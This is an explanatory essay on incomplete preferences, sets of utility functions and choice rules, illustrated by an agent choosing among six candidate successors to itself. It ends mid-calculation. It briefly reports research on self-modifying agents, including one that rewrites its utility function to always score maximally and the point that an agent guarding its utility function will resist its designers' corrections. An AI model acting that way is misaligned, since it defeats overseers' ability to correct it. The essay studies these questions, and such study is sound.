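# Incomplete preferences, sets of utility functions and the choice of a successor agent

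## Preference gaps and the choice of a successor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it wants and believes. In the standard theory, the agent either prefers one of any two options or considers them equally good, and a single *utility function*, which assigns a number to each option, represents all its preferences. An agent with *incomplete preferences* has at least one pair of options where it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. Economists and philosophers have studied such agents since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with human decisions in mind, such as which career to take up or which of two people to save.

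Some agents can choose to change themselves. A program that can edit its own source code, for example, may act differently or pursue other ends after the edit. The agent that would exist after a given change is a *successor*. Choosing among successors is an ordinary decision problem with an unusual *menu*, or set of available options, and an agent whose preferences have gaps may be unable to rank most of those options. What it should do then, and whether it has reason to remove the gaps, depends first on what a gap is.

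### Gaps and ties

An agent *weakly prefers* A to B when it holds A to be at least as good as B. It *strictly prefers* A to B when it weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A. It is *indifferent* between A and B when it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a *preference gap* between them when it weakly prefers neither to the other.

Standard theory requires weak preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other, which rules out gaps by definition. They are *transitive* if, whenever the agent considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also considers A at least as good as C. An agent with transitive preferences can still have gaps, because transitivity applies only when the agent already makes the first two comparisons.

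A preference gap and a tie look alike from the outside. The agent doesn't prefer either option, and a person might say "I'm indifferent" in both cases. We can tell them apart by making one option slightly better or worse and asking again. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and then the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. The picnic is clearly better at the old fare than at the new one, but the person might well have no preference between bowling and the picnic at either fare. If bowling had tied with the picnic at the old fare, the extra ten cents would have made the person prefer bowling.

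Write A for the dearer picnic, A+ for the cheaper one (A with a ten-cent bonus) and B for bowling. The reasoning then goes:

1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. It prefers A+ to A.
3. It does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Suppose it were indifferent between A and B. Then, by step 2 and transitivity, it would prefer A+ to B.
5. That contradicts step 3, so the agent is not indifferent between A and B. Step 1 has already excluded a strict preference, and only a gap remains.

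Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces it to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. The argument works because anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other.

The stakes can be much higher than a tram fare. In another case from Bales and colleagues, a person can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both, and the government offers free grief counselling only to the relatives of flood victims. Saving the father therefore comes with a small bonus, but it would be odd to let the counselling settle the choice. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie, but only a large enough one settles a choice across a preference gap. If the tram fare rose to a month's wages, almost everyone would go bowling.

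The argument assumes transitivity, and Raleigh (2023) objects to it on this ground in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. Someone who is sure of completeness can accept the first three steps, insist that A and B must be tied because no other relation is left, and conclude that transitivity fails. This reasoning is logically correct, so the picnic example cannot prove on its own that a rational agent may have gaps. But the defender of completeness must then accept a strange circle of preferences, in which the agent holds that A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is strictly better than A. Van Hees and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences contain no such circle, there is a gap somewhere among the three options, though it may lie between A+ and B instead of between A and B. Raleigh is still right that the case against such circles has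 to come from somewhere other than the picnic example.

### Doubts about completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its modern axioms, including completeness, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, but they thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory without it. According to McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, Aumann considered all the axioms implausible as descriptions of how people behave, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose.

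One common argument against completeness as a standard of rationality is that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not oblige it to have a judgement about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* attributes this view to many philosophers. It says most decision theorists accept a compromise due to Richard Jeffrey, on which an agent may have gaps in its preferences so long as they could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. A *completion* is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences.

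Bales and colleagues also argue that an agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes but the agent can perform only finitely many computations, so a theory that requires complete preferences demands the impossible and is a poor guide. This argument seems less decisive for programs than for people. A program can have complete preferences over infinitely many outcomes with one line of code that ranks them by the amount of money in an account. Completeness is hard for a finite agent when it cares about many things in ways no short formula captures.

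A sceptic can still deny that there are any gaps to explain. Raleigh reports the philosopher Donald Regan's view that a fully rational person in the picnic case would be *uncertain* whether one option is better or the two are equal. Some experimental evidence bears on one version of this denial. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes an online experiment with over 1,300 people, which mostly used money gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Subjects could report that they preferred one gamble, were indifferent, or did not know how to rank the two. The researchers estimated each subject's preferences from their answers, leaving out the "don't know" ones, and paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Subjects therefore had a reason to withhold answers they did not trust. In the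 main sample, 39% reported being unable to rank at least one pair, although this happened in only about 3% of comparisons.

Nielsen and Rigotti then told other subjects the exact probability of the event, and the same share reported a gap. So uncertainty about the facts is not the main explanation. Subjects' uncertainty about their own tastes might explain the reported gaps, but it is hard to see what experiment could distinguish that uncertainty from a gap in preferences.

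An agent that always picks an option may still lack a complete ranking, because forced choices can hide preference gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti made subjects in the same experiment pick one gamble every time, violations of transitivity became far more common, and the subjects' reported gaps and ties could explain about a third of them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the same problem in the data that developers use to train language models. Annotators must choose one of two answers and cannot record that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such an annotator's choices will appear irrational in the training data, since the annotator may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow.

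### Choosing a successor

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models self-modification as a formal decision problem. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the *policy* (the rule that maps everything so far to a next action) that will govern its next step. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of a policy. Keeping its current policy or utility function is one of the options, and the agent evaluates it in the same way as the others.

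An agent's choice of successor depends heavily on how it evaluates the candidates. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. They consider three kinds of agent in this position.

A *hedonistic* agent evaluates the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It types the command, since every position will then look perfect to it. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as though it will keep following its present policy. All modifications therefore look equally good to it, and it may wreck itself by accident. A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and also predicts what the modified program will actually do. It predicts that the modified program will play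 bad chess, because any move will satisfy it. Its present utility function rates bad chess poorly, so it does not type the command.

For a realistic agent with present utility function u, the value of choosing successor S is

E[ u(next step) + γ · V(everything after that, with S making the choices) ]

where E is the expectation by the agent's present beliefs, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V is also a sum of discounted u-scores. The successor's own utility function enters only as a cause of its behaviour. This is the sensible standard for successor choice generally, because the agent doing the choosing has no other preferences to choose by. If it deferred to the successor's own preferences, the winner would be whichever candidate was easiest to please.

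Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will only change itself in harmless ways, in the sense that each later version also acts optimally by the *original* utility function along the course of events that actually occurs. They assume that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification would do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that the result does not hold for agents with bounded rationality. An agent that protects its utility function will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in it.

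The theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, which is especially relevant to preference gaps. An agent with a single utility function assigns each successor one real number, so it can rank any two successors unless their numbers are exactly equal. Tied successors are equally good by the agent's only standard, so it loses nothing by flipping a coin, and an extra thousandth of a point for one of them would break the tie.

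An agent with preference gaps has no such guarantee. It may be unable to rank many possible successors, which may differ greatly in ways it cares about, and slightly improving one of them will leave most of the gaps in place. Picking arbitrarily among these successors differs from breaking a tie between equally good options, and a proof in which each future has a single score does not cover it.

### Six candidates

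Suppose an agent has two utility functions, u1 and u2, and is choosing a successor from six candidates. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes how a person might come to be in this position by regarding more than one utility function as a reasonable basis for decisions when the functions conflict. The example doesn't depend on what u1 and u2 measure. Each score is the value that one of the agent's *present* utility functions assigns to the result the agent expects from having a given candidate in charge.

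| Candidate | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Successor 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Successor 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Successor 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Successor 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep (the present design) | 4 | 6 |

The agent considers one candidate at least as good as another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both functions. (Representation theorems give the conditions under which a set of functions can describe an agent's preferences in this way.) This relation is transitive, because if one candidate scores at least as high as a second on both functions, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first scores at least as high as the third. The agent has no exchange rate between points of u1 and points of u2, so it cannot add each candidate's two scores and pick the largest total.

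Six candidates make fifteen pairs. The agent can rank four of them:

| Preferred | Over | On u1 | On u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor 3 | Successor 4 | 7 against 6 | 5 against 4 |
| Successor 3 | Successor 5 | 7 against 3 | 5 against 3 |
| Successor 4 | Successor 5 | 6 against 3 | 4 against 3 |
| Keep | Successor 5 | 4 against 3 | 6 against 3 |

The other eleven pairs are gaps, not ties, since no two candidates have the same score on both functions. The agent could rank all six candidates using either function alone. Successor 1 comes first and Successor 2 last under u1, and the two swap places under u2.

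The small-improvement test gives the expected result here. The agent cannot rank Successor 4 against Keep, because Successor 4 scores higher on u1 (6 to 4) but lower on u2 (4 to 6). Successor 3 scores one point more than Successor 4 on each function, so the agent prefers it to Successor 4. But the agent cannot rank Successor 3 against Keep either, because Successor 3 still scores lower on u2 (5 to 6). An improvement of two points on each function would have been enough for the agent to prefer the improved candidate to Keep, because its scores of 8 and 6 would beat Keep on u1 and match it on u2.

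Successors 1 and 2 each form a preference gap with every other candidate on the menu. The agent prefers its present design to Successor 5 but has no ranking between its present design and any of the other four successors.

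## Representing incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions

The agent with six candidate successors considered one at least as good as another exactly when it scored at least as high on both u1 and u2. This is an example of a *multi-utility representation*. A set U of functions represents an agent's preferences if, for any options x and y,

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

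The agent strictly prefers x to y when x scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It is indifferent when x and y have equal scores on every function. It has a gap when x scores higher on one function and y scores higher on another. If U contains only one function, gaps cannot arise and the representation is the same as in the standard theory.

Almost any preferences have such a representation if the agent knows what each option leads to. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, credit the economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok with the general result, which requires only that preferences be transitive and that each option be at least as good as itself. To represent these preferences, the set can contain one function for each option z, which gives x a score of 1 if the agent considers x at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise. If x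 is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, so x never scores lower than y on any function. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0. Intransitive preferences have no such representation, because comparing scores on a fixed set of functions always gives a transitive relation.

### Why one function is not enough

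Aumann's 1962 theory used a single utility function, which gives x a higher score than y whenever the agent strictly prefers x, and an equal score whenever the agent is indifferent between them. McCarthy and colleagues point out that such a function does not fully describe incomplete preferences.

For the six candidates, let v be the sum of u1 and u2. Successor 3 scores 12, Successors 1 and 2 score 11 each, Successor 4 and Keep score 10 each, and Successor 5 scores 6. These scores match all four of the agent's strict preferences. But the agent prefers Successor 3 to Successor 4 and has a gap between Successor 3 and Keep, and the scores are 12 against 10 in both cases, so v alone doesn't distinguish the preference from the gap. The function is still useful for choosing, since the agent never strictly prefers another option to the one with the highest v.

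### Options with uncertain results

An agent rarely knows exactly what a successor will do, so it usually has to compare *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extended the representation to lotteries in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives their result in this form:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

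Here E_p[u] is the average u-score of the outcomes of lottery p, weighted by their probabilities. The agent calculates each lottery's expected score on each function separately, then compares the two lotteries. Besides transitivity, its preferences must satisfy two conditions.

*Independence* requires that p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with any third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of q with that lottery. An agent that prefers Successor 3 to Successor 4 must also prefer a coin toss between Successors 3 and 2 to one between Successors 4 and 2, because the tosses differ only in the outcome on heads.

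*Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in preference, and it comes in several strengths. A weak version, *mixture continuity*, requires that y is at least as good as z if mixtures of x and y are strictly better than z however small the share of x. An agent that puts safety absolutely before speed violates this. Suppose x is safer than z, and y is exactly as safe as z but slower. The agent prefers any mixture of x and y to z, because any share of x adds some safety, but it prefers z to y.

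### The cone of improvements

Independence gives the preferences a simple geometry, which McCarthy and colleagues take from earlier work by Shapley and Baucells. Moving from q to p shifts probability from some outcomes to others, and we can write this shift as p − q. Whether the agent welcomes a shift does not depend on where it starts. Suppose p is at least as good as q, and moving from q′ to p′ makes the same shift. Then:

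1. By independence, ½p + ½q′ is at least as good as ½q + ½q′.
2. Because the shifts are equal, p + q′ = p′ + q, so ½p + ½q′ is the same lottery as ½p′ + ½q.
3. So ½p′ + ½q is at least as good as ½q′ + ½q. Independence lets us remove the shared half, which leaves p′ at least as good as q′.

Scaling a welcome shift up or down leaves it welcome, again by independence, and the sum of two welcome shifts is also welcome, by transitivity. A set of shifts with these two properties is called a *convex cone*.

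Each utility function divides the possible shifts into those that lower its expected score and those that do not, with a flat boundary between them. The cone consists of the shifts that lower no function's expected score. We can also construct U from the cone. If the cone includes its own boundary, then for any shift outside it we can find a flat boundary with the whole cone on one side and that shift on the other. Each such flat boundary gives a utility function, and together these functions make up U. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

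In the running example, we can plot each change of successor by its gains on u1 and u2. The welcome changes fill the upper-right quarter of the plane. Moving from Keep to Successor 3 gains three points on u1 and loses one on u2, so neither this move nor its reverse lies in that quarter. If the agent had complete preferences, the cone of welcome changes would contain every change or its reverse. It would therefore fill at least half the plane, and a single utility function is enough to describe a half-plane.

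### When the set exists

McCarthy and colleagues study how much continuity the theorem needs. They work with *mixture spaces*, which are sets of options that can be combined in any proportion, as lotteries can. The *dimension* of such a space is its number of independent directions, which is n − 1 for lotteries over n outcomes. Any preferences with an expected multi-utility representation must satisfy independence and mixture continuity. Whether these two conditions are also sufficient depends on the dimension:

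- If the dimension is countable (finite, or as large as the set of whole numbers), they are sufficient.
- In every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both conditions and still have no representation.
- Adding a third condition, *countable domination*, makes them sufficient in any dimension.

Countable domination limits how many scales of importance the agent's preferences can have. It requires a countable list of improvements such that every improvement is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list. The condition is sufficient for a representation but not necessary, since McCarthy and colleagues also give preferences that violate it and still have one.

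Mixture continuity guarantees only that a convex cone contains the endpoints of every line segment whose interior lies in it. In uncountable dimensions, a cone can meet this condition and still not be an intersection of closed half-spaces, which a representation by a set of utility functions requires.

Leonetti finds a similar result for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. Under a stronger continuity condition, the representation always exists if the set of outcomes is countable and can fail to exist if it is uncountable. The set is countable if a program describes outcomes in finite strings of text, because there are only countably many such strings. Outcomes that vary along a continuous scale, such as exact times or distances, are uncountable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem covers many of these cases but requires a stronger form of continuity.

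### Different sets, same preferences

In standard expected utility theory, an agent's utility function is unique except for its unit and its zero point. A set of functions is much less unique. McCarthy and colleagues, generalising a result of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone of functions, once we add all the constant functions to each. In other words, none of the following changes the preferences:

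- multiplying any function in the set by a positive number
- adding a constant to it
- including a new function that is a positively weighted sum of existing ones, or a limit of such sums
- dropping a function that the others generate in this way

We can rescale each function separately, so the ranking given by a total like v depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Successor 3 had the highest total, but if we multiply u1 by ten, Successor 1's total rises to 101 and Successor 3's only to 75.

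We could also add the average of u1 and u2 to the set without changing the agent's preferences, because a candidate that scores at least as high as another on both functions also has at least as high an average. But Successor 3 ranks first on the average, with 6 against 5.5 for Successors 1 and 2, even though it ranks first on neither u1 nor u2. This matters for E-admissibility, a rule that permits an option only if it ranks first on some function in the set.

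One way to avoid choosing a set arbitrarily is to use the largest one, which contains every function that never gives a better option a lower score than a worse one. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) proposes treating this whole set as the agent's utility. When there are finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities describes the set, so standard optimisation software can work with it.

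### What the functions may stand for

The functions have several interpretations. Leonetti mentions a decision maker made up of several agents, and a car buyer who compares price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok interpret the set as reflecting a decision maker's uncertainty about their own future tastes or attitudes to risk. The online essay *Why Not Subagents?* imagines two parties who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. They might therefore gain from a contract that fills the gaps in their joint preferences.

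The mathematics is equally compatible with all of these interpretations, so it does not show that an agent with gaps contains *subagents*, smaller agents with complete preferences of their own. Adding the average of u1 and u2 to the set {u1, u2} leaves the represented preferences unchanged, so we cannot infer from the preferences whether there are two subagents or three. The construction at the start of this section uses one function for every option, but we would not conclude that a person choosing from a long menu contains a subagent for each dish. Even complete preferences can be represented by two functions, such as u and 2u + 1. To find out whether an agent has subagents, we would have to examine its internal workings, for instance whether separate processes can each block a decision.

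The functions may also stand for completions. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and cannot rank B against either. Bales and colleagues list some of its completions, and there are five in all:

- B is better than A+
- B ties with A+
- B lies between A+ and A
- B ties with A
- B is worse than A

The five agree that A+ is better than A and on nothing else, so together they recover both the preference and the gaps.

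Not every function in a multi-utility representation is a completion, though, because a function may tie two options that the agent strictly ranks. An improved Successor 4 with scores of 8 and 6 would be strictly better than Keep, but u2 gives both a 6. We can remove such ties without changing the preferences by replacing u1 and u2 with all the functions u1 + εu2 and u2 + εu1, where ε is any positive number. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, in countable dimension, any preferences with a multi-utility representation also have one without such ties.

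Suppose A+, A and B are three trajectories, or whole courses of action, and an agent with incomplete preferences has set out on B. Only the completion that ranks B strictly highest would have required this choice. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues, about a case of this kind, that it would be a mistake to attribute that completion to the agent because of that choice. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way.

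### Gaps in taste and gaps in belief

Some gaps in an agent's preferences come from its beliefs rather than its tastes. Suppose one successor will score 10 if an untested component works and 0 if it fails, while another is certain to score 5. If the agent has a single utility function but its probabilities that the component works range from 0.3 to 0.7, the risky successor's expected score ranges from 3 to 7, so the agent cannot rank the two. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory for such agents that uses a set of probability functions instead of a set of utility functions.

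Testing the component would close this gap, but if the agent already knew exactly what Successor 4 and Keep would each do, no test would close the gap between them, because that gap comes from how the agent values the results.

An agent may have gaps of both kinds. Petersen cites a 2017 theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which shows that each agent in a broad class of such agents can be represented by a set of pairs. Each pair has a probability function and a *desirability function*, which is a utility function defined on propositions. Petersen then assumes the agent has precise beliefs, so only the desirability function varies between pairs. The six-candidate example uses the same assumption.

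### The two opaque boxes

The expected-utility version compares lotteries by taking expectations on one function at a time. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a puzzle that puts this procedure in doubt. Someone has a gap between items A and B, and adding a dollar to either does not close it. A coin toss decides which item goes into the left of two opaque boxes and which into the right. The person then sees a dollar go into the right box and must choose a box. Writing A+ and B+ for the items with the dollar, the possible results are:

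| | A is in the left box | B is in the left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | A | B |
| Take right | B+ | A+ |

On every utility function, the right box's expected score, ½u(A+) + ½u(B+), is higher than the left box's, ½u(A) + ½u(B), so the person must prefer the right box. But they also know that, however the coin landed, they have no preference between the boxes' contents. If they could look inside, they would be free to take either.

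Hare gives arguments on both sides and leans towards the view that the person must take the right-hand box. He points out that the dollar is a reason to take it, and the person knows of no reason to take the left-hand one. He also compares the puzzle with a simpler choice between one opaque box that holds A or B and the same box plus a dollar. Everyone would take the dollar there, and the chances of each outcome are the same as in the puzzle.

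Bales and colleagues argue that choosing the left box is permissible. Their principle, *Competitiveness*, permits an action if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They object that Hare's first argument treats the dollar as a separate reason, although the person cares about the whole outcome. In their counterexample, a person whose house has burnt down chooses between two boxes with vouchers for a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. The right box has an extra dollar. Each box has an equal chance of each voucher and of a free suit, but only the left box can contain the suit together with the casual voucher, a combination the person values far above any other. Counting items separately favours the right box because of the dollar, but the left box is clearly the better choice. This is a good objection to Hare's first argument, but it does not affect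 the expected-utility version, because each utility function scores whole outcomes.

They also point out that Hare's comparison with the single box depends on a fair coin. Suppose we roll a die instead and put A in the right box only on a six. In the one-box game, taking the dollar is still obviously right. But with two boxes, the left box has a five-in-six chance of containing A and the right box a five-in-six chance of containing B+, so some utility functions favour the left. Bales and colleagues find this sensitivity to the odds suspicious. It seems less suspicious given that, with the die, the left box offers a better chance of A to weigh against the dollar.

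In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) give the most developed reply to Competitiveness. Like Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, they defend *stochastic dominance*, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. They first reject the appeal to what the person would think after looking inside. Someone choosing between a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails knows they will prefer one bet once the coin lands, but they should be indifferent now.

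Their positive argument is that it should not matter which side of a fair coin gives A and which gives B. If it doesn't matter, the left box is as good as a gamble that gives B when the right box gives B+, and A when the right box gives A+. The right box is better than this gamble in every state, so by transitivity it is also better than the left box.

To show that the sides of the coin do not matter, they introduce an outcome C that is worse than both A and B in every respect. A might be eating an apple, B eating an orange and C eating poison. There are no gaps between C and the other two, so it should be uncontroversial that the agent does not mind which side of a coin gives the apple and which the poison, and likewise for the orange. Now take three equally likely states and list what a gamble gives in each:

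1. Start with (A, B, C).
2. Swap A and C to get (C, B, A).
3. Swap B and C to get (B, C, A).
4. Swap A and C to get (B, A, C).

Each swap involves C, so the agent is indifferent at each step, and by transitivity it is indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both of these gambles give C in the third state. The *sure-thing principle* allows an agent to ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, so the agent must also be indifferent to swapping A and B. A defender of Competitiveness has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the agent's indifference to the seemingly harmless swaps with C.

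### Preferring a gamble to an outcome but none of its prizes

A coin toss between Successors 1 and 2 has an expected score of 5.5 on both functions, so the agent strictly prefers it to Successor 5, which scores 3 on both. This is strange because the agent has a gap between Successor 5 and each of the other two, so it does not prefer either possible result of the toss to Successor 5.

This violates *negative dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) illustrates the conflict with a collector called Mira. She values matchsticks and marbles linearly, so a tenth marble matters as much to her as a fourth, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk itself. She has a preferential gap between keeping her present collection and gaining four of either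 item while losing two of the other. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these trades she makes. The expected result is a gain of one matchstick and one marble, which she would prefer to her present collection, but she prefers neither trade to it.

Lederman shows that it is not enough for Mira to reply that expectations are the wrong way to value gambles that mix the two goods. Suppose she uses expectations only for gambles where a single good varies, and also accepts independence. Here (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

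1. She is indifferent between her present collection and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). The same goes for an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between her collection and a roll of a four-sided die with prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers this new roll to her collection.
4. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) varies only the matchsticks, so it is worth (−2, 4) to her. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
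5. By independence, the improved roll is worth the same to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to her collection.

In a companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves more general versions, some of which allow for risk aversion and diminishing value. Mira may also accept some trades between marbles and matchsticks, as long as she has gaps for some trades in each direction.

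A set of utility functions can satisfy negative dominance if it includes some extremely cautious ones. One such function assigns 1 if Mira loses nothing and 0 otherwise. Her present collection gets 1 and the Hard Game gets 0, so she no longer prefers the game. But with this function in the set, she would not prefer any gamble with a chance of loss over her present collection, even a coin toss in which she could win a hundred matchsticks or lose one.

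### What each side must give up

Those who keep independence and ordinary attitudes to risk must give up negative dominance. Lederman finds the resulting preferences bizarre, since Mira has no interest in gambling for its own sake. Francis and Gustafsson think such preferences can be sensible. In their example, one job pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone might have no preference between the first job and either outcome of the gamble, but still prefer the first job to the gamble because its pay and holiday are both above the gamble's averages.

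Repeating the Hard Game also counts against negative dominance. Two plays might leave Mira with two more of each item, which she prefers to her present collection. Under negative dominance, she may therefore prefer two plays to none, but may not prefer one play to none. It is hard to see why the second toss should make such a difference.

Those who keep negative dominance must give up independence, and with it the cone and the expected-utility representation. Lederman shows that negative dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with using expectations whenever the agent can rank all of a lottery's outcomes. But he has found no simple formula for such preferences, and they are odd. In the theory he uses for the proof, Mira is indifferent between her collection and each of the two gambles in step 1, but not between her collection and the die roll that combines them.

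Competitiveness has an even worse consequence. Suppose Mira can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so her expected gain is zero. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so her expected gain is one marble. If she has a preferential gap between the two gambles' results on heads, and another between their results on tails, Competitiveness permits her to choose the first gamble, even though each gamble involves only one good and comparing expected gains would favour the second. Lederman considers this a strong argument against the principle.

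One can also keep negative dominance and reject incompleteness, as Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) do in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* for what is morally better or better for a person. They combine negative dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With some modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incompleteness. However, the argument depends on negative dominance, which the job example gives defenders of incompleteness a reason to reject.

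The six candidates' scores are expected utilities, each calculated with one function, so they depend on this way of handling uncertainty being correct. If the agent knew exactly what each successor would do, it could accept the same scores whichever side of the dispute it took.

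## Maximality, E-admissibility and other rules for choosing

The obvious rule is to choose an option that is at least as good as every other on the menu. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can always do this on a finite menu, but an agent with gaps in its preferences often cannot. None of the six candidates qualifies, for example, since each has a gap with at least two others. The philosopher Seamus Bradley suggests in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that a rule for such agents may have to settle for rejecting options with a clear flaw, without treating the remaining options as equally good.

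Most rules of this kind come from work on agents who have one utility function but are unsure of the probabilities. Each probability function in such an agent's set gives every option an expected utility, just as each utility function in U does for an agent with incomplete preferences. The definitions therefore apply to sets of utility functions too, although the scaling of those functions causes problems for three of the rules.

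### Five rules and six candidates

- *Maximality* permits every option except those to which the agent strictly prefers something else on the menu.
- *E-admissibility* permits an option only if at least one function in U gives it the highest score on the menu, or the joint highest.
- *Interval dominance* forbids an option only if its highest score on any function is below some other option's lowest score.
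- *Maximin* permits the option whose lowest score is highest.
- *Maximax* permits the option whose highest score is highest.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, find maximality in Aumann's 1962 paper. The economist Amartya Sen later analysed how it differs from choosing the best option, and the statistician Peter Walley became its main advocate. The "E" in E-admissibility stands for expectation. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1952, and the philosopher Isaac Levi developed it into a theory of choice.

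To apply the rules, let U contain every weighted sum w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2, for w from 0 to 1. Including these sums doesn't change the agent's preferences.

| Candidate | u1 | u2 | Score at weight w | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | 1 | 10 |
| Successor 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9w | 1 | 10 |
| Successor 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 + 2w | 5 | 7 |
| Successor 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 + 2w | 4 | 6 |
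| Successor 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep | 4 | 6 | 6 − 2w | 4 | 6 |

The five rules give these results:

| Rule | Permissible candidates |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4 and Keep |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3 and Keep |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Maximin | 3 |
| Maximax | 1 and 2 |

Interval dominance forbids only Successor 5, whose highest score of 3 is below Successor 3's lowest score of 5. It permits Successor 4 because its range, 4 to 6, overlaps with Successor 3's range, 5 to 7. But the ranges overlap only when Successor 4's score on u1 is compared with Successor 3's score on u2. Successor 3 scores one point higher than Successor 4 on every function, so maximality forbids Successor 4.

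E-admissibility depends on which candidate ranks first at each weight. Successor 2 ranks first when w is at most 5/11, Successor 3 when w is between 5/11 and 4/7, and Successor 1 when w is at least 4/7. No other candidate ranks first at any weight.

### Why Keep passes one rule and fails another

Maximality and E-admissibility disagree only about Keep, which maximality permits and E-admissibility rules out. Keep scores at least as high as Successor 3 when 6 − 2w ≥ 5 + 2w, that is, when w is at most 1/4. It scores at least as high as Successor 2 when 6 − 2w ≥ 10 − 9w, that is, when w is at least 4/7. Some weights meet each condition, so nothing on the menu dominates Keep, but no weight meets both, so Keep is not the best option under any weight.

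The agent can justify keeping its present design over Successor 3 by citing a function that puts most of the weight on u2, and over Successor 2 by citing one that puts most of the weight on u1. This defence is enough under maximality, which lets the justifying function vary with the rival. E-admissibility requires a single function that justifies the choice against all rivals at once, and no such function exists. Keep comes closest at w = 5/11, where it is still 9/11 of a point behind the top candidates.

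A lottery makes the weakness of Keep more vivid. Suppose the agent could install Successor 2 with probability 0.4 and Successor 3 with probability 0.6. The expected scores are

- on u1: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.6
- on u2: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

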